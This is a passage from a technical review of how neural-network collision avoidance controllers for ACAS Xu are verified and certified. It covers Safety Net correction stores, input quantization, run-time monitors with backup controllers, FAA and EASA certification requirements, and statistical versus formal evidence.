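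$$(3+1)\times 100 \;+\; 2\times(100+1)\times 100 \;+\; (100+1)\times 5 = 21{,}105$$

At four bytes per parameter, the 40 networks take up 3.22 MiB. Each network covers 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, or 53,792 situations, so all 40 cover 2,151,680. The networks are wrong in 0.35 per cent of these situations, or about 7,500. The store holds an entry of about 210 bytes for each error, so it needs about 1.5 MiB.

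The VCAS store is much larger, with about 814,000 entries. The final result is surprising because the typical VCAS network left a far smaller share of errors than the typical HCAS network in the tests of different designs. One difficult network could explain it, since a 20 per cent error rate in one of the nine would raise the average to 2.2 per cent even if the other eight were perfect.

Both Safety Nets are fast enough for ACAS X, which needs only one advisory per second. On a desktop processor, they took less than 50 microseconds on average to choose an advisory.

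### How much memory the network saves

Christensen and colleagues report that the HCAS Safety Net is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the original table, and the VCAS Safety Net just over one. Both would fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. However, they compare both with the 4 GiB table for ACAS X, not the much smaller tables for HCAS and VCAS. The VCAS table takes up 1.22 GB, about five times as much as its Safety Net. The HCAS grid they used would take up about 43 MB with all five scores, about nine times as much as its Safety Net.

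Even these comparisons are too favorable to the Safety Nets. They round every input to the nearest grid point and return only the best advisory, so a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point would give the same output. The sizes below for the plain lists, and for HCAS with a compact store, are calculated from the published grids and error rates.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Net as released | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
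| Safety Net with a more compact store | about 3.3 MiB | about 20 MiB |
| Plain list, one byte per situation | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
| Plain list, packed into three or four bits | 0.8 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

A packed list is smaller than either version of the Safety Net and needs no network, so the network saves no memory for these two simplified systems.

Storing only the errors could save memory in a full-sized system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network. If 40 networks each got 0.35 per cent of those wrong and every stored error took 21 bytes, the store would need about 3.5 GB, compared with 48 GB for a list with one byte for every situation. That is still far more than 512 MB, and Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes do not represent a production system.

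### What happens between grid points

Aircraft in flight are almost never exactly at a grid point. The HCAS grid has a direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 ft, this shifts the intruder's rounded position sideways by up to about 1,650 ft, more than three times the separation that the controller must preserve. The grid also has only one speed, 200 ft/s for both aircraft.

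The table-based systems instead interpolate scores between grid points from the scores around them. The two methods can give different advisories, as these invented scores show.

| Direction to the intruder | Left turn | Right turn | Better advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (grid point) | −0.10 | −0.12 | Left |
| 9° (grid point) | −0.50 | −0.10 | Right |
| 4° (interpolated) | −0.28 | −0.11 | Right |

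The Safety Net rounds an intruder at 4 degrees to 0 degrees and so orders a left turn, although interpolation clearly favours a right turn. It agrees with the table 100 per cent of the time only at the grid points, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave continuous coverage to future work. Damour and colleagues' check covers the space between the points, but it would accept either turn here because the corners of the grid cell have different advisories.

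The Safety Nets also do not preserve the scores, because their networks learned only the best advisory. ACAS X needs the scores to average over several possible positions of the intruder and to apply online costs, so a designer would have to find another way to do both.

Checking single points has one advantage over using a solver. It runs the actual program, so it also covers the program's rounding errors, provided the engineer repeats the check on the type of computer the aircraft uses.

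### Rounding the inputs so that an engineer can check every case

Rounding the inputs can also make a network easier to verify without storing corrections. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) rounded each input before passing it to the network, so they had only a finite number of cases to run. They could not obtain the original ACAS Xu table, so they extended HCAS to four speeds for each aircraft and trained two networks for one previous advisory and one value of τ.

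| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 units | 7 of 100 units |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Time to run all 860,672 cases | 0.38 s | 0.87 s |
| Time for the solver ReluVal to check property 9 | 0.62 s | 171 s |

The full run used a single processor core and is enough to check any number of single-decision properties. It also scales much better with network size than ReluVal. At the smaller network's speed, 1.2 billion cases would take about nine minutes. Rounding added about 2 per cent to the network's running time.

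Jia and Rinard checked Property 9 by running the network on the 60 grid points that the property covers. But some inputs just inside the edge of the property's box round to grid points outside it, so by their own definition the check should include another 30 points. They appear to have left these out.

The main drawback of rounding is lost accuracy. Jia and Rinard consider this loss acceptable because Julian and colleagues found that using the nearest grid point worked well in simulation. A finer grid reduces the error, but halving the step for all five inputs multiplies the number of cases by 32. Running every case finds the network's mistakes but does not correct them, and it does not prove that an entire encounter is safe. Bak and Tran, for instance, could prove their rounded controller safe only for restricted speeds.

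### Monitors and backup controllers

Some learned controllers have no reference table, so engineers cannot list the controllers' mistakes in advance. Engineers can instead add a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the controller during flight and switches to a backup when necessary.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing system of this type. A network plans a route around an intruder as 20 waypoints, so other software can check the whole route before the aircraft flies it. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft were already too close together at the start. The simulated intruder flew straight and the system knew the intruder's exact position, so 2 per cent is a high failure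 rate. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a monitor. They demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a monitor that Collins Aerospace built for a neural planner on a test aircraft. The network and a backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the intruder aircraft's path, checks the separation along both routes and selects one. The tests included a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no success rates. Analysis with the solver Marabou also showed that Boeing's network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is the kind of mistake a monitor should catch.

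*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a talk abstract, describes a flight demonstration in which such methods guaranteed that there would be no unintended behaviour. That guarantee can be no more reliable than the monitor's prediction of the intruder's path.

A monitor has to act early, because an aircraft cannot stop and a backup that takes over too late may have no safe manoeuvre left. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, solve this by always keeping a safe plan in reserve. At each step:

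1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should keep the aircraft safe afterwards.
3. The monitor checks the whole plan. If it is safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it in place of the old plan.
4. The aircraft flies the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor keeps the rest.

If the check fails or takes too long, the aircraft continues with the old plan, which the monitor has already checked. The aircraft therefore stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, even if neither controller is reliable. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, while the same networks with the monitor kept all the aircraft at least 1,500 ft apart.

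The method needs an accurate model of everything that can affect safety. In the F-16 simulation the system controlled all the aircraft, but a real intruder makes its own decisions. An intruder flying at 185 ft/s that may turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction, as HCAS allows, could be about 640 ft to either side of its straight path after 20 seconds and about 2,500 ft after 40. A monitor that allows for every possible turn would reject many plans that would have been safe in practice.

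Needless interventions also have drawbacks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing. If the aircraft seems likely to leave the taxiway, the system first slows it down, which gives the estimates time to improve and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The monitors intervened correctly when a network trained only on morning images had to steer in the afternoon. An aircraft in flight, however, cannot stop. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup easier to verify than the network. Ancel (2024) reports flight tests of a different system, in which either the monitor or a pilot can trigger the emergency response.

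### As good as the table, but no better

A Safety Net removes the errors that compression introduces, so its benefit depends on how much harm those errors do. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the first array of networks would have had about a fifth fewer near mid-air collisions if it had always agreed with the table. The final networks already did as well as the table, so a Safety Net would not have lowered their average risk, though it might have prevented rare failures that don't show up in the average.

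A Safety Net would also have preserved any mistakes in the table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues point out that ACAS X has to avoid collisions while interrupting pilots as little as possible, and that no design can fully achieve both when pilots are unpredictable. The table is therefore a compromise. If the prototype table contains the turns to the right that led to Bak and Tran's overtaking collision, a Safety Net would reproduce that collision exactly.

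A Safety Net gives limited protection against false inputs. It removes any small regions between grid points where the network alone would give bad advice, so an attacker can't exploit them. But if an attacker moves the input closer to another grid point, the controller gives the table's advisory for the wrong situation. The software can reject values outside the permitted range, but a phantom aircraft at a plausible distance passes that test.

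A monitor can detect false data only if it has independent information. The taxiing monitors used several types of sensor, so they could detect an error in one. In the Collins collision avoidance tests, the two planners and the monitor all appear to have relied on the intruder's ADS-B position. If so, a false broadcast would have misled all three.

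## What certification requires and which evidence meets it

The FAA in the United States, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, has to approve a learned controller before anyone can fly it in ordinary airspace, with or without a Safety Net or a monitor. Both agencies judge software largely by how its developers specified, wrote and tested it, and a trained network fits that approach badly.

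### How authorities approve software

Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and work out the worst consequence if each one fails, following ARP4754, a guideline from SAE International. They then assign an assurance level to the software and hardware that perform each function. DO-178C, a standard from RTCA, sets out what the software's developers must do at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Parts of the program that tests must exercise |
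|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | – | No requirement |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no requirements. The probabilities come from the rules for large airliners and apply to a whole function, not to its software. DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate, because programs fail from design mistakes rather than wear. Higher levels require more checks, and people independent of the developers must do more of them.

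Manufacturers develop the software in TCAS II units to Level B. The level for a drone's collision avoidance system depends on the drone and where it flies.

### Which requirements a network does not meet

At Levels A to C, developers must trace the source code to requirements. The code that runs a network is easy to trace, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and engineers can't say which requirement a particular weight serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, count this among the main obstacles to approval. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in overcoming it.

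Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, is almost meaningless for a neural network. TCAS II has separate branches for its many rules, so testers need many different encounters to reach them all. The program for an ACAS Xu network is a few loops that multiply, add and compare the result with zero. A single run executes every statement, and it almost certainly produces both outcomes of the comparison, because some of the 300 hidden units will be active and others inactive. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

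Developers use code coverage partly to look for unintended functions. If tests based on the requirements never reach some piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This check cannot find a neural network's mistakes, because they do not come from separate code. The right turns in Bak and Tran's overtaking collision came from the same weights that produce the correct advisories.

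The ACAS Xu networks have one advantage over most others, because the lookup table gives the correct advisory for every situation on its grid and can therefore serve as their specification. Networks that process camera images have no equivalent, since nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image.

A computer calculated every entry in the ACAS X table, so an engineer cannot explain each one. Regulators still accepted ACAS X after validating the logic as a whole, in what Katz and colleagues describe as a rigorous process. A manufacturer that could prove its network reproduces the table would therefore have a much simpler case to make than one with an entirely new controller.

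### EASA's approach

EASA calls its answer learning assurance. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will also work on inputs it was not trained on. The usual development process is V-shaped: engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then test their way back up. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

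1. Write requirements for the learned part and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it may work.
2. Collect data that represent those conditions, and check their quality.
3. Train the model and verify it against the requirements.
4. Convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer.
5. Verify that program, then the complete system.

The process came out of a project with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020, and a second project completed the study of its steps, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). EASA (2024) reports that a later research project, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to test data quality, robustness and performance on new inputs. Verifying the model twice makes sense because rounding can make the program on the aircraft behave differently from the trained network.

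None of this is binding law yet. EASA handles early applications through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. It issued a general one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in April 2022. The detailed objectives are in a concept paper, whose latest final version is Issue 2 (March 2024).

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, a draft open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds coverage of reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during operation.

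EASA's formal rulemaking task, RMT.0742, is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its replies. A second proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace says EASA planned it for 2026.

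EASA (2026) sorts systems by autonomy. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human involvement. The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. A drone that turns automatically while a remote pilot supervises would probably be Level 2, and an unsupervised one would probably be Level 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

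The limit on assurance levels is even more restrictive. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no machine learning in Level A or B items. In other items, it would initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. The ACAS Xu networks meet this training condition because they learned from the table's scores, but a network that replaced the logic in a Level B system would not qualify, however good the evidence for it. The separation policies that learned by trial and error fail the training condition.

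### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA handles certification project by project. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. The agency wants to start by approving low-criticality functions and models that no longer change after training, and to use existing methods where they work. If those methods do not work, the FAA and the company agree on a solution in an issue paper.

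In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics for which companies should write requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines unintended behaviour as the output for inputs outside the domain. A wrong advisory inside the domain would then be a matter of precision or expected error. This seems risky for collision avoidance, because average error can be low even if the system turns a few aircraft into each other's path.

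Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first issue that covers only supervised, offline learning, and only where the safety analysis calls for Level C or lower. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

The committee was aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

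The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses on the development process rather than the finished product. Solvers and exhaustive comparisons with a table check the finished network regardless of how it was trained, so their results may suit the FAA better than training records. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rulemaking.

*FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to align their approval processes for advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. The reported commitments do not include common requirements for machine learning.

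### What authorities have approved

The closest precedent for the ACAS Xu networks is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower calculation, much as the ACAS Xu networks replace a large table. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such a network can meet the requirements for several types of equipment.

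Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can accommodate a neural network. It is a useful precedent, but the function is at Level D, where DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing of source code. The approval therefore avoided the requirements that neural networks have the most trouble meeting. The pilot can also ignore a poor recommendation from this function, but would have little time to question a collision warning.

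No AI-based traffic detection system appears to have received approval yet. Daedalean has been seeking approval for PilotEye, which detects other aircraft in camera images, and for a helicopter version. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that Daedalean expected Level C approval by the end of the year.

That October, AOPA, the US pilots' association, wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager then mentioned early 2026 as a possible approval date for a traffic detection system, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. No announcement seems to have followed. Even if approved, PilotEye only shows traffic to a pilot and does not decide how to avoid it.

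### Formal methods and the ACAS Xu assurance case

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the use of proofs as certification evidence in a joint project, ForMuLA, and published their report in 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They wanted to prove, for instance, that a small change in the sensor readings changes the estimate only slightly, and that signs of greater wear never increase it.

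Properties of the second kind are harder to write for collision avoidance. A closer intruder usually requires a stronger response, but the optimal table gives no alert when it is too late for any manoeuvre to help.

In 2022 Gabreau and colleagues published an assurance case for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller, the original Safety Net. An assurance case is a structured argument that starts from a claim about safety, breaks it down into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

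1. The lookup table is the formal specification of the controller.
2. Solvers show where the network's advisories are consistent with the table.
3. The controller stores the table's entries for all other regions.
4. The controller therefore agrees with its specification everywhere.

The conclusion follows if the first three claims are true, but the solvers had checked the second only for aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. The case therefore shows how an applicant could argue, but it is not an argument that a complete ACAS Xu controller is safe.

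The first claim also assumes that the table is right. DO-178C has a similar limitation because it is mainly a way to check software against its requirements. The flight control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 broadly met requirements that were themselves dangerous.

Christensen and colleagues matched their own Safety Nets to the objectives in EASA's Issue 2. One of these, LM-04, requires a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical learning theory provides such limits, typically of about this size:

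$$\text{difference in error rate} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the network's complexity. One ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters and learns from about 2.66 million table entries. Even on the generous assumption that *d* is no larger than the number of parameters, the limit would be about 7 percentage points, which is far too loose for a safety-critical system.

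A Safety Net avoids the problem because the full comparison with the table covers every input on the grid. For the same reason, its developers can argue that they don't need the separate test data EASA normally expects. The comparison also addresses LM-10, which requires verifying the trained model, and IMP-11, which requires verifying the program on the aircraft. But for IMP-11, the developers would have to run the comparison on the same type of computer the aircraft uses.

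Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into one objective for limits calculated in advance and another for checks on the finished model. Christensen and colleagues see this as an advantage because a Safety Net meets the second objective exactly. But they say the theoretical limits are still too loose to meet the first for large networks. If both objectives remain, a developer may still need EASA to agree that an exhaustive check makes the advance calculation unnecessary.

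### Relying on a solver

Developers who use a software tool in place of a required check may have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that use. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how to do this. The requirements are strictest for tools that could put an error into the flight software, such as code generators. A solver used for verification could miss an error but not introduce one, so it would normally face less strict requirements.

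A tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output. EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools. A solver's counterexamples are easy to verify independently, but its proofs need certificates. With certificates, the developers could qualify a small checker and use any solver, including one written largely by AI, such as vibecheck. Otherwise, they would need evidence about the solver itself, and a good competition result is unlikely to be enough.

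DO-333, another companion document, allows proofs to replace some tests if the method is sound. The developers would also have to show that a property proved for the ideal network still holds for the program on the aircraft.

### Deliberate attack

Safety analysis deals mainly with accidental failures. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. An attacker can make both fail at once, so the calculation no longer applies.

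DO-326A and its European equivalent, ED-202A, set out a separate process for deliberate interference. Applicants identify how an attacker could reach each system and how that would affect safety. They then add protections until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test those protections. The process covers unauthorised electronic interference, including malware, but not physical attacks or jamming.

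False transponder replies seem to belong in this process, although they enter through an antenna that has to accept signals from unknown transmitters. Printed patterns and bright lights are harder to classify because the attacker never accesses the aircraft's electronics. A developer who treated them as purely physical attacks could omit them from the security analysis, and would also omit them from the safety analysis because they are not accidents.

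The joint standard will not close this gap soon. SAE International and EUROCAE have left information security out of the first issue, and in August 2025 their new security subgroup was still writing its charter. EUROCAE lists a report on security concerns as a draft, due at the end of 2026. For now, applicants would have to combine DO-326A with the robustness objectives in EASA's concept paper, which covers small disturbances but was not written as a security process.

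### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a single-decision property | Verification of the network against a written requirement | Sequences of decisions; requirements nobody wrote |
| Proof of local robustness | Limits on sensitivity to input errors | Untested points; larger or repeated errors |
| Search for harmful input changes | Discovery of weak points | Whether others exist when the search finds none |
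| Proof over whole encounters | The safety requirement for the complete system | Cases outside its assumptions about sensors and the intruder |
| Random simulated encounters | Expected risk in ordinary traffic | Very rare failures; hostile intruders |
| Adaptive stress testing | Discovery of the most likely failures | How often failures occur |
| Attacks on radio and camera sensors | Security risk assessment | Whether the avoidance logic is sound; other equipment |
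| Solver competitions and proof certificates | Confidence in the proof tool (competitions) or in one proof (certificates) | Rounding on the aircraft's computer |
| Comparison with the table at every grid point | Complete verification against the table on its grid | Situations between grid points; mistakes in the table |
| Run-time monitor with a backup | Limits on the harm from a bad output | False data that mislead the monitor as well |
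| Flight trials | Integration with real sensors and aircraft | Failures too rare to appear in a few hundred flights |

### Proofs

Researchers disagree about which evidence a regulator should rely on most. Some favour proofs, which cover every input in their range, however unlikely. They can point out that no practical number of flight tests would reveal a one-in-a-billion failure, and that an attacker may look for the inputs that random tests miss.

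The main objection to using a proof as evidence is that it covers only the property someone wrote down. None of the ten standard properties for the ACAS Xu networks would have ruled out the overtaking collision. Properties based on a complete analysis of the aircraft's motion, such as those Teuber and colleagues checked, largely answer this objection. But they depend on an accurate model of the aircraft, the sensors and the intruder, so a regulator would have to examine the model as carefully as the proof.

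### Statistical bounds

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to use statistics instead. An authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would use statistical tests to show that the system's probability of failure stays below that limit. The tests need no access to the network's weights and work for networks far too large for a solver to verify.

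Their main tool, RoMA, makes many random changes to one input and records the highest score among the wrong answers each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error. If *p* is the true average and *p̂* is the estimate from *n* inputs, then:

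$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

gRoMA needs about 18,000 inputs to give an estimate within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing that margin to one in 100,000, the limit for a Level C function, takes about 18 billion inputs, each with its own set of random changes. RoMA can estimate rare failures from fewer samples by using a bell curve, but the estimate depends on the tail of the curve, where there are few samples to check the fit.

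Levy and Perl report that RoMA's results for ACAS Xu networks were within 1 per cent of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for an exact method. This is close, but an error of one percentage point would be ten million times the one-in-a-billion limit. Other methods can also now do more than this comparison suggests. Li and colleagues took less than seven minutes per network to calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a different failure probability, though the bounds were several percentage points apart.

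For networks this small, running enough random tests is easier than choosing inputs that represent real flights. If three billion random inputs produce no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below one in a billion. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, that many runs would take about 22 minutes on one processor core. However, the result is valid only for the input distribution the tester used.

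The aviation precedent is also weaker than Levy and Perl suggest. They cite the one-in-a-billion limit as a model for AI regulation, but DO-178C does not require developers to show by sampling that software meets it. They also explicitly exclude deliberate attacks, for which the probability of a random change is a poor guide. The case for statistical evidence is much stronger for camera networks with millions of parameters, where nobody can specify all the inputs and a complete proof is usually infeasible.

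### Limits on what the network can do

A third group would design the system so that the network's mistakes cannot matter. Christensen and colleagues argue that even the least accurate network can be part of a certifiable Safety Net, because the stored entries correct all its errors on the grid. The UK's Military Aviation Authority also favours this kind of approach. It recommends models that stay fixed after training and notes that system design can make the AI component less critical (MAA, 2025).

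This option is the most practical for a controller as small as ACAS Xu's turn logic and requires the least trust in the training. But someone still has to show that the protection works, including between a Safety Net's grid points and when a monitor receives false data.

The design may also receive less certification credit than its developers hope. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level just because the learned component is part of a larger system. An independent monitor outside that component might justify a lower level, but the store in a Safety Net probably wouldn't, because the network still chooses most of the advisories by itself. EASA's present limit would exclude even a Safety Net that matched the table perfectly, unless the assigned level was C or lower.
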